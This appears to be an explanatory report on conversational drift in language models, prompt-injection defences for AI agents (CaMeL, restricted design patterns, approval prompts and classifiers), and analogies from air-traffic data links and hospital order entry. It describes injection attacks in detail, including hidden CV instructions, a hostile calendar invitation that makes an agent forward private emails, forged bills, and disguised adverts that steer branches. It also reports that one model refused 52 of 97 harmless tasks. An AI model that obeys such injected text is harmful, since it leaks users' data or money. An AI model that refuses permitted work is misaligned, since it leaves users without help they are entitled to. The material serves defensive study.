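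The models lost more consistency than ability. Their best runs were only 16% worse than when they received the full instruction at once, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. A user could get a correct program from one conversation and a useless one from another that contained the same information. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause this inconsistency.

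The problem did not affect every task. When the two models translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, their scores barely changed, because each new pair of sentences left the earlier translation intact. Scores seem to drop when a new requirement changes the whole answer.

The simulated user was unusually passive. A real user who saw the answer "three hours" might object that Jay's snowballs are melting, but the simulated user just supplied the next piece of information. On the other hand, every simulated conversation eventually included all the information the model needed, which real ones often don't. Laban and colleagues think they probably underestimated the problem, but it might affect users less if they correct the model promptly.

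### Is the model misreading the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different explanation. Developers train models to be helpful, so when a request is incomplete, a model guesses what a typical user would want. If the user then adds a detail without rejecting the guess, the model may treat this as approval. On this account, the model can still do the task the user wants but has misidentified it.

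They tested a remedy they call a mediator. Before the main model answers, a second call to a language model rewrites the conversation as one complete request. The mediator follows a few general rules, which another model derives by comparing failed conversations with successful instructions. In the snowball example, it would ignore the earlier answer of three hours and write out the full problem, including the melting.

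| Model | Full instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

These are averages over four of the original six tasks. The figure of 92.7 for GPT-5.2 looks slightly too high, since its four task scores average 91.1. Rewriting recovered between 55% and 62% of the loss. Simpler aids helped GPT-4o-mini much less. A summary of the conversation raised its score from 53.6 to only 54.7, and a memory system that retrieved facts about the user raised it to 56.5.

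The results for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also show that the problem persisted in models newer than those in the 2025 study. These two models are now about a year old, and current ones may cope better, but GPT-5.2's performance fell even more than GPT-4o-mini's. Improvement on complete instructions evidently didn't make models more reliable on incomplete ones.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that larger models or better training alone can't solve the problem, because the conversation doesn't contain enough information to identify what the user wants. Their own results are evidence against this. The mediator is itself a language model, and it recovers much of the loss from the same conversation with a few general rules. The user has supplied every requirement by the final turn, so a model that learned to reread them all and discard its earlier guesses could do the same without a mediator.

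### Comparing the remedies

Laban and colleagues also tried repeating information, so we can directly compare several ways of giving GPT-4o the same instructions. The scores are averages over four tasks.

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one list, in a new conversation | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn, then the full list at the end | 76.6 |
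| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points higher when given the full list of requirements in a new conversation than when given the same list at the end of an old one. The old conversation added only the model's earlier attempts and the user's partial statements of the same requirements, which evidently lowered the score.

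That is good evidence for starting a new chat, provided the user restates the requirements there. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then pasting the result into the new chat. The user first has to notice that something has gone wrong, and should check the summary because the model may omit a requirement it has lost. A new chat may help against persona drift only until the user returns to the same emotional subject.

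A turn limit forces the user to start a new conversation with none of the earlier context. It does little to prevent task drift, which can occur within two turns. Under Bing's original cap, someone with the snowball problem would have mentioned the melting in the fifth and last turn, with none left to correct a wrong answer. A cap could still stop a slow escalation like the one between Qwen and the user who thought they were uncovering a new mind. Most of Bing's testers would rarely have noticed the limit, but people with complicated problems had to explain them again.

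Clearing the conversation can also remove warning signs. If someone mentions losing their job and, ten messages later, giving away their possessions, a system that clears the conversation after five turns can't connect the two. In May 2026, OpenAI announced updates to ChatGPT meant to detect risk that emerges over time (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*).

Reminders are the least disruptive remedy, because software can insert them without interrupting the user. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens (roughly 60 words) that described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and included an example of how to reply with a bare command. This brought nearly all the models close to the top of the assistant scale.

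The test favoured the reminder, though, because telling a model that it has no preferences and then asking for its favourite programming language nearly gives it the answer. On other strict formats, an exchange with the same structure but no mention of the model's character worked equally well. Ding and colleagues accept that their reminder has a general effect and is not a specific cure for drift. None of these studies tested whether the reminder would help a model respond safely to someone in distress. Reminders also did little to prevent task drift. Repeating every earlier requirement at each turn raised GPT-4o's score by only six points.

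A developer can instead change what happens inside the model. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the Assistant Axis, a method they call activation capping. If h is the model's internal activity, v is the axis scaled to length one and τ is the minimum, the software replaces h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

Here h·v is the reply's position along the axis. In the earlier example with two numbers, suppose the minimum is 5. A reply at (3, 3) is two units too low, so the formula moves it to (5, 3). A reply at (7, 9) is above the minimum, so it does not change.

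In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to role-based attacks by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. There is less evidence on drift itself. Lu and colleagues replayed a few conversations with the same user messages, and the altered models encouraged isolated users to seek contact with other people instead of promising to be their only companion. These examples are promising, but they don't show how often the method would work.

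Capping doesn't limit the user's turns or on-screen choices, but it may narrow the range of what the model will write. Requests for a rougher or more ironic voice also moved models away from their default, and none of the four tests measured creative writing. A novelist might find the capped model dull without knowing why. Only someone with access to a model's internals can apply the method, so a company that rents a model from another developer would usually have to ask that developer to do it. Capping also has no obvious bearing on task drift, since a model can lose track of melting snowballs and still be a polite assistant.

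A form is the best-supported design for reducing task drift. None of these studies tested a form, but the model kept nearly all of its original performance when given the single list, which, like a form, provides every requirement at once. The list had an advantage over real forms because the researchers knew in advance exactly which details each task needed. A form's designer has to guess those details, its users may not yet know what they want, and answering its questions takes time, as in the web-page experiment.

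A product could combine the two by letting the user talk freely until the goal was clear, then having software put the requirements into a form for the user to check. A fresh copy of the model would receive only the completed form. This resembles the mediator, except that the user sees the rewritten request before the model acts on it. Someone who noticed that the melting was missing could add it then, though the user would have one more screen to read.

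## Software agents limited to fixed actions and plans

In the drift experiments, models went wrong while talking to their own users. An agent also reads emails, web pages and files written by other people, some of whom may want to control it. The model is now the one at risk of manipulation, so the most important restrictions are on what it can do rather than on what the user can say.

### Prompt injection

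In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may treat that sentence as the recruiter's instruction.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers fixed that problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. A language model has no such separation. The developer's instructions, the recruiter's request and the CV all reach it as text, and it predicts what should come next. David C therefore thinks that developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should concentrate on limiting the damage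 it can do.

Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prioritize its user's instructions, marking outside text as data, or adding a filter for suspicious passages. None of these methods guarantees protection, because attackers can reword an attack until a version works.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how much rewording an attack helps the attacker. They tested ten defences on five models, first with a fixed attack and then with attacks that another model rewrote over six rounds. The rewriting model was told only whether each version had succeeded. A filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. The filter also removed harmless text that the agent needed, so the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 67% to 44%.

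Newer models resist hijacking much better, even without restrictions on their actions. In a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

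*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more recent figures. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test agents in July 2026 with attacks tuned on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Without additional safeguards, about 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had an interest in the result, and attackers who adapted to the newer models might succeed more often.

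Even a low success rate matters when attacks cost almost nothing to send. If the contest's lowest rate held elsewhere, someone who emailed an attack to 1,000 agents would hijack about five of them.

### Six restricted designs

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker can fool the model. They doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe with current models, so they ask which limited agents would still be useful. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

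One of their examples is an assistant with access to its user's email and calendar. The user asks it to send today's schedule to "my boss John Doe". Before it looks at the calendar, the assistant commits to a plan with two steps:

1. Read today's calendar.
2. Write an email to john.doe@company.com.

Suppose a stranger sends the user a calendar invitation containing instructions to forward private emails to another address. An unrestricted agent would choose its next step after reading the invitation, so it might search the inbox and send the emails. The fixed plan has no step that searches the inbox, and it already specifies the recipient's address.

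But the model still writes the message after reading the invitation. The stranger could make the model leave out a meeting, change a time, or add a request that John Doe approve a payment. The email would come from someone he knows and look genuine.

Even the choice of recipient is safe only because the assistant knew the address before it read anything untrusted. If the plan had included searching old emails for the address, an attacker could have planted a false one there.

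This design is called plan then execute. The table compares it with the other five.

| Design | What it restricts | What it guarantees | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from ready-made commands and never sees the results | Text in the results can't influence the model | Wrong choices from the list, including choices caused by text the user pastes in |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its steps before it reads outside material | Outside material can't add a step | What goes into each step, such as the text of an email |
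| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | One document can't change how the system treats another | A wrong answer about the hostile document itself |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside material and has no tools | The model with tools never reads the hostile text | False or harmful text from the second model |
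| Code then execute | The model writes a program before it reads outside material, and software runs it | Outside material can't change the program | The data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query | The request can't influence how the model words its reply | The query itself, and any hostile text in the results |

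The action selector is the design closest to a menu. A shop's chatbot might let customers type anything but respond only by fetching a link to their last order or sending them to the page for changing a password. This is safe if every command on the list is safe, but a customer with a problem those commands don't cover gets no help. In the calendar example, the assistant could have a ready-made command that copies the day's entries into an email. The invitation's text would still reach John Doe, but it couldn't influence the user's assistant. If John Doe had his own assistant reading his email, the attack could start again there.

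Map-reduce suits jobs with many documents. If a user wants to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, a separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. The system can send a malicious file by mistake, but that file can't make it send any others.

In the dual-model design, ordinary software stores the second model's output under a label. The first model can then ask the software to email whatever is stored under that label without reading it. The code-then-execute design extends this by having the first model write a complete program that can include such requests.

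Context minimisation deals with hostile users. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to offer a huge discount. The chatbot turns the request into a search for current offers, and the software deletes the customer's message, including the instructions, before the model uses the results to write a reply.

A plan must also be specific. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. Instructions in a hostile file could still lead it to find private documents and move them to a public folder.

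### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known working version of these ideas. It separates control flow, meaning which tools the agent uses and in what order, from the data that passes through them. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. It would handle the calendar request like this:

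1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the calendar. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, formats the entries and emails them to John Doe.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from.
3. A second model, which has no tools, formats the calendar entries. The planning model never sees them.
4. Before sending the email, the software checks it against security policies. One policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

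The program can contain branches, such as one for an empty calendar and another for a full one. Outside text can affect which branch runs, but it can't add a new branch.

The policies are meant to keep data from going to the wrong place, but they don't check whether the data is true. If John Doe is allowed to see the calendar, the software will send him the altered schedule.

Someone also has to write the policies, and strict ones block legitimate work. For example, a rule that payments may go only to saved contacts would block payment of a forged bill, but also of a new plumber's first bill. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without policies because many sets were possible and the choice would have affected the results. Their figures therefore show what separating control flow from data can do by itself.

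### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

In the systems tested, a main agent receives the user's request and passes parts of it to specialised agents, such as one for email and another for calendars. Each model attempted 97 ordinary tasks and then 949 test cases that included an attack.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
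|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

On average, CaMeL cut successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. It helped most with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were easy to hijack, but those two models also completed far fewer tasks with it. GPT-5.5 completed 13 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks with CaMeL, and no attacks had succeeded against it without CaMeL. The attacks were not adapted to GPT-5.5, so it may still be vulnerable to others. A company using CaMeL with such a model would accept lower task completion in exchange for protection against attacks that the test didn't include.

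(Fable 5's low scores are partly due to caution. It refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test. On the other 45, it completed 91% without CaMeL and 84% with it.)

The few attacks that still worked all exploited the step where one agent instructs another. In a separate demonstration with GPT-5.2, a user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The applicant database contained a hostile instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. CaMeL stopped that text from affecting the database agent or the main agent. But the main agent then pasted the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated everything it received as a request from its user. The messaging agent sent both the message to Julie and the email to the outside address.

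Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with a version called multi-CaMeL, in which agents send each other instructions and data through separate channels. No attacks succeeded against it, but GPT-5.5's task score fell further, to 66.0%. They also acknowledge that the software can sometimes fail to track that a piece of data depends on an untrusted source.

They argue that the performance loss tends to shrink as models improve. GPT-5.5's results support this, since it also lost only eight points under multi-CaMeL in a second test, on industrial maintenance tasks. But Fable 5 lost more than 20 points in that test, despite doing slightly better than GPT-5.5 without protection. The trend is plausible, but five models are too few to rely on it.

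CaMeL also did well against the rewritten attacks that defeated filters. Ma and colleagues found that no more than 1.8% of these attacks succeeded on any of their five models. But agents again completed fewer ordinary tasks with CaMeL, 26% to 53% compared with 63% to 90% without a defence.

ROPE, a less restrictive design by Ma and others, may balance security and usefulness better. It checks where sensitive details such as a payee came from, and generally accepts them only if they trace back to the user. With GPT-4o-mini, it allowed 4.4% of the rewritten attacks and completed 60% of ordinary tasks, while CaMeL allowed none but completed only 26%. ROPE's higher rate of successful attacks might be acceptable for an agent that books restaurants, but probably not for one that makes bank transfers.

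### Attacks that need no new step

An attacker can exploit a fixed plan without changing it. One of the tasks in these tests is to pay the bill in a certain file. The plan is to read the file, find the amount and the payee, and make the payment. If an attacker has replaced the bill with a forged one, every step still runs as intended, but the money goes to the attacker.

CaMeL is much weaker against attacks that supply false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that in tests, these attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 25.0% of the time with CaMeL's separate models. Adding policies lowered the rate only to 23.1%. The second model extracted the wrong values from the text, and the rest of the program used them.

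The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but a click at the same point on the screen might close a window or delete a file, so it is hard to write a general rule for clicks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this kind of work. A planning model writes a program with branches for everything it predicts might appear on the screen, and a second model looks at the screen to choose which branch to run.

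Attackers couldn't add steps to the agent's plan, but they could disguise an advert as a cookie notice. The plan already had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advert and went to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried to detect it by comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and by checking with a second model, but neither method is guaranteed to catch it.

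### Work that can't be planned

Most of the failures on ordinary tasks in the experiments by Peters-Gill and colleagues came from fixing the plan before seeing the data. Unlike an unrestricted agent, a CaMeL agent can take another step after an unexpected result only if the planning model provided for that result in the plan. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output beforehand, so the researchers had to add it to the tool descriptions.

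Some of these failures could be hard for a user to notice. When one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period. The main agent's program had no step to check for this, so the main agent used the wrong data. This differs from task drift because the original request was still intact.

Other requests can't be planned at all. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list on a website. The actions to take are specified in the list, so an agent that can't take instructions from outside text can read the list but not carry it out. The user could copy the tasks into the request, but then the agent would save the user less work. Unrestricted agents were also most vulnerable to attack on requests of this kind. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the fixed attack succeeded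 in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside text, compared with 43.3% where the user specified everything.

Security experts have suggested an even broader restriction, that a model reading text from someone should have no more power than that person. David C repeats this rule from an online discussion. Under it, an assistant reading a stranger's email couldn't open the user's files, because the stranger can't. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the rule's author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

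### Workflows and agents

Developers were already weighing flexibility against predictability before these security designs appeared. In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separated fixed workflows from agents that choose their own steps, a distinction many developers still use.

The company recommended the simplest design that works. A workflow suits a well-defined task, such as writing an outline, checking it against criteria, and then writing the document. It can also sort customers' messages into refunds, technical problems and general questions, and send each kind to a different process. An agent is better when nobody can predict how many steps a task will need, as with a change to a large program that might affect two files or 20. An agent costs more to run, and a mistake at one step can lead to others.

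This advice was mainly about cost and reliability, so it sometimes conflicts with the security designs. Anthropic considered customer support a natural fit for an open-ended agent because it combines conversation with actions such as refunds. For a similar chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a list of approved requests.

An AI product can combine open conversation with fixed limits on what the model can do. For example, a shop could let customers explain a problem to a chatbot in their own words, while its software gives the model access only to the logged-in customer's orders. Customers then couldn't use the chatbot to cancel someone else's order.

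Since then, companies have let coding agents work longer without supervision. Anthropic reports that engineers at Nuro leave research agents running overnight and review the finished code in the morning. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries before engineers see the results. In both cases, people review the work at the end instead of at every step.

### Approval prompts

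Many agents have relied on a different safeguard, where they can propose any action but need the user's permission to take it. The permission prompt is itself a narrow interface, typically showing the user one command to allow or refuse. In principle, this safeguard covers cases that no planner foresaw, but it works only if the user reads the command, understands it and has enough information to judge it.

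Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage, but they had to set up access to each new tool. They could also turn the prompts off and let the agent act without approval.

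According to Anthropic, users approved 97% of the permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

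Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

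The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Even if people were three times as careful with their own work, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands. Unlike cognitive forcing, a permission prompt doesn't require the user to think before deciding.

The experiment also tested the company's replacement, auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking for permission each time.

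This comparison covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocked harmless ones. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, though, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

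Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Claude Code's paid plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the change to most Claude apps. The evidence supports replacing routine prompts with a classifier, but attackers can still try to fool it. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, designed attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had improved it. That is a much better record than the testers had, but it falls short of the guarantee that comes from withholding a tool or fixing the agent's plan.

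Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves, even though people in an experiment missed 86% of dangerous commands. But someone who reviews one important change a day may be much more alert than someone answering their fiftieth prompt of the afternoon.

### Approving a whole plan

Asking users to approve a plan once, before the agent starts, would reduce the number of prompts. Users also seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of permission requests. Many of those rejected plans probably raised no safety concern, since a user may just want the work done differently. Still, users can't be approving every plan automatically if they reject so many.

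The calendar plan is easy to check because it has only two steps, and a user who sees the wrong address can stop it. Plans for harder tasks are much longer. In a simple test with email, calendars and similar tools, CaMeL's plans averaged 52 lines of code and about four branches. In the harder computer-use experiments by Foerster and colleagues, the average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, and about half of the steps were there only in case something went wrong and never ran.

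Those extra branches make the agent more useful, because a fixed plan fails in any situation it doesn't cover. Even so, the computer-use version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unrestricted models. The branches also give an attacker more paths to choose from and the user more to read. Few people would check 213 lines of code before letting an agent fill in a spreadsheet, and many couldn't understand them.

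The plan for the calendar request looks the same whether or not the invitation is hostile, because the false text appears only when the plan runs. The user would therefore have to read the finished email as well as the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful reader could miss private data hidden in invisible characters.

A short summary would make a long plan easier to approve, but a language model writing the summary might leave out the one branch the user would have objected to. Ordinary software could instead list every person and website the plan can send data to and every file it can delete. That list would be less complete for an agent that works by clicking, because the software can't always tell beforehand what a click will do.

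## Air traffic messages and hospital order forms

Pilots and doctors used fixed commands for dangerous work long before people had to approve AI agents' plans. Air traffic control moved some of its radio messages to a text system with a set vocabulary, and hospitals replaced handwritten prescriptions with computer forms. Researchers in both fields studied the errors people made with both the old and new methods.

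### Set messages for pilots

Controller–pilot data link communications (CPDLC) lets air traffic controllers send non-urgent instructions to a screen in the cockpit instead of speaking them over the radio, as SKYbrary's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* explains. Controllers build each instruction from standard elements with blanks for details, such as "CLIMB TO REACH [level] BY [time]". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses 26 tables in *ENR 7.2 Data Link Procedures* to list the messages and replies it authorises over the ocean.

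Crews answer most instructions with one of three replies. WILCO, short for "will comply", accepts the instruction, UNABLE refuses it, and STANDBY asks for time. The FAA's domestic rules, *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, allow only a few other replies, mostly for technical problems. The rules also forbid controllers from using CPDLC for some tasks, such as clearing an aircraft out of a holding pattern.

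Over the ocean, crews and controllers can also write free text, though the FAA tells them in *Chapter 14. Data Link Communications* to use the set messages where possible. Cardosi and Lennertz (2017) explained in *Flight Deck Human Factors Issues for National Airspace System (NAS) En Route* that the first service for aircraft cruising over the United States would reject any message containing free text, so the controller would never see it.

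Radio stays available both over the ocean, where the FAA requires a voice backup, and over the United States, where crews can choose whether to use CPDLC while cruising, according to the Data Communications Implementation Team's *NAS Data Communications Guide* (2025). Crews therefore have a more open interface alongside CPDLC's narrow one.

### Mistakes on the radio

A pilot who receives an instruction by radio repeats it, and the controller listens for differences. If the controller says 24,000 feet and the pilot reads back 25,000, the controller should correct the pilot at once. The pilot's mistake is called a readback error, and a controller's failure to correct it is called a hearback error.

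Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control*, counted both kinds in ten hours of recordings from June 2016. Controllers gave 1,169 clearances and instructions. The results were close to those of a 1993 study by Cardosi.

| | 1993 study | Kansas City, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions read back wrongly | 0.76% | 0.77% (9) |
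| Wrong readbacks that the controller missed | 11% | 22% (2 of 9) |
| Instructions that pilots asked to hear again | 1.4% | 2.4% (28) |

Both people missed only two errors, or about one in 600 instructions. Eight of the nine wrong readbacks concerned the radio frequency for the next controller, and the other an altitude. The count leaves out pilots who repeated an instruction correctly and then did something else, so the true rate of misunderstanding is probably higher.

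Radio's other weakness is that only one person can usefully speak on a channel at a time. The Kansas City channels were in use 35% of the time on average and 64% in the busiest hour, and almost 2% of transmissions overlapped with another. The busiest periods came with heavy traffic, bad weather and turbulence, when pilots also had the most reason to ask for a new route or altitude.

Pilots usually answer radio instructions quickly. When controllers told them to change frequency, the reply began an average of eight seconds after the instruction began. In 8% of cases the pilot didn't answer at once and the controller had to try again, and the slowest reply took more than eight minutes. Cardosi and Lennertz expect both pilots and controllers to answer text more slowly because they have to open and read each message, which is a good reason to keep urgent instructions on the radio.

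### What text prevents and what it adds

A strong accent or rushed speech can't make a text message harder to understand, and the crew can reread it. The message also goes to only one aircraft, so another crew can't accept it by mistake, although the controller can still send it to the wrong aircraft. Frequency changes are an obvious use for text because they made up half of the instructions on the Kansas City tapes and nearly all of the readback errors.

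Lennertz and colleagues describe controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC), a system for exchanging text messages, as immune to readback and hearback errors. That is true partly because crews don't read instructions back. When a crew replies WILCO ("will comply"), the controller learns that they accept the instruction but can't check how they understood it.

ASRS's *CPDLC Domestic Operational Issues* (2023), a collection of reports that American crews submitted voluntarily, describes two pilots who misread a clearance before take-off. The clearance told them to climb as their departure procedure specified and to "EXPECT 13000 ft". Both read "expect" as "except" and set 13,000 feet as their target altitude. The aircraft climbed above its assigned altitude and came into conflict with other traffic. The controller might have heard the mistake if the pilots had repeated the clearance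 aloud, but they acknowledged it by pressing a button, which did not show whether they had understood.

Text can also weaken the two pilots' check on each other. Both hear a radio instruction at the same time and can interpret it separately. But if one pilot reads a text message aloud, the other tends to "see" what they just heard. Cardosi and Lennertz therefore recommend that each pilot read the message silently before they discuss it. They concede that busy crews can't do this for every message, but insist on it for any that changes the aircraft's path.

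Standard wording doesn't stop people from reading what they expect, either. Suppose a controller sends these two elements together:

- AT 14:30 CLIMB TO 35,000 feet
- CLIMB TO REACH 35,000 feet BY 14:45

The crew should stay level until half past two, but crews often overlook the first line and start climbing immediately. Each line is clear on its own, and the error comes from combining them. Lennertz, Cardosi and Yost (2019), in *The Effects of Conditional Clearances on Altitude Deviations*, think this happens because "BY" messages are much more common than "AT" messages. Earlier research had found that crews climbed early especially when the instruction came by CPDLC instead of radio.

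Some cockpit systems can load a new route straight from the message, so the crew doesn't have to type it. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for flight crews and other aviation staff, reports that this led to problems at Teterboro Airport near New York. In 2022, the FAA recorded 20 cases there of aircraft leaving their assigned path because crews hadn't reloaded their departure procedure after a message changed part of the route. OPSGROUP describes a similar case at New York's JFK airport, where a Boeing 777 crew misread a changed clearance while taxiing under pressure to get moving. Loading the new route deleted their departure procedure, and they found out only when controllers asked why they weren't following it.

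Messages can also queue up unseen. CHIRP's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) growing pains* reproduces a report in which a pilot heard the chime, looked at one message and missed another. The crew hadn't properly acknowledged either message, and found this out only after the controller asked. Worse, a fault in the Iridium satellite network once delivered clearances hours after they had stopped applying, according to FlightGlobal. A spoken instruction can't be delayed like that. The fault has since been fixed, but the international pilots' federation warned that crews couldn't see when a controller had sent a message.

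Problems with CPDLC continue after years of use. In January 2026, the FAA warned that crews in the oceanic airspace controlled from Gander, Canada, were answering route messages late or incorrectly. Shieff (2026), in *NAT CPDLC Route Uplinks*, says this added to radio congestion and controllers' workload, both of which CPDLC is meant to reduce.

Incident reports show how an error happens but not how often, so these cases don't provide a rate to compare with the one in 600 on the radio. Lennertz and colleagues intended their recordings as a baseline for a later comparison with CPDLC. The recordings alone can't show how many errors CPDLC prevents.

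### The party line

Everyone on a radio frequency hears everyone else, which pilots call the party line. A crew about to land might hear the controller clear another aircraft onto the same runway and speak up. They might also hear the crew ahead report turbulence and ask for a different altitude. Only the addressee receives a CPDLC message, so other crews can't overhear it.

Researchers anticipated this problem. Midkiff and Hansman (1992), in *Identification of Important "Party Line" Information Elements and the Implications for Situational Awareness*, examined which overheard information pilots would miss. *'Party line' information use studies and implications for ATC datalink communications* summarises surveys and simulator studies in which pilots consistently rated overheard information as important, and some items as critical. They valued it most near the airport and on approach, according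 to *Preliminary analysis of pilot ratings of 'part line' information importance*, and most often named traffic and weather as what they needed for an overall picture.

These were mostly pilots' opinions, and the party line also causes errors. Neumeier and Mitman, in *Flight Deck Party Line/Situational Awareness*, searched incident reports and found crews who had made dangerous decisions because they overheard wrong information or misinterpreted what they heard. Almost half of the cases in which the crew's own action was the error involved a clearance meant for an aircraft with a similar call sign. CPDLC should prevent most of those errors.

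Restricting CPDLC to non-urgent messages also limits the loss, because the busy talk on approach, which pilots value most, stays on the radio. But CPDLC can remove another check. Pilots normally call in when they enter a new controller's area. On the Kansas City tapes, they gave their altitude in 93% of these calls, so the new controller could notice if it was wrong. With CPDLC, a controller can tell the crew to "monitor" the next frequency instead of calling in. Some people fear that these silent transfers will cause more aircraft to lose contact, although parts of New Zealand, Australia and Canada have used them successfully for many years.

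### Order forms in hospitals

With computerised order entry, doctors choose a patient, drug, dose and schedule on a screen instead of writing a prescription by hand. The pharmacy gets a legible order immediately, and software can check it against the patient's allergies and other drugs.

*Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention on prevention* (Bates, Leape and colleagues, 1998) is one of the best-known early evaluations. It covered six units of a large hospital for six months before the hospital introduced order entry, then the same units and two more for nine months afterwards. Half the units also changed the role of their pharmacists, which made no further difference.

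The researchers counted serious errors that nobody caught before they reached the patient. The rates are per 1,000 patient-days, which is equivalent to 100 patients each staying ten days.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious errors that reached patients | 10.7 | 4.86 | −55% |
| Errors that could have caused harm but didn't | 5.99 | 0.98 | −84% |
| Errors that caused harm | 4.69 | 3.88 | −17% |

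The overall fall is unlikely to be chance, but about 86% of it came from errors that harmed nobody. The fall in harm was not statistically significant. Preventing near misses is still worthwhile, since some would eventually hurt someone, but "55% fewer serious errors" suggests a much larger benefit to patients than the study found.

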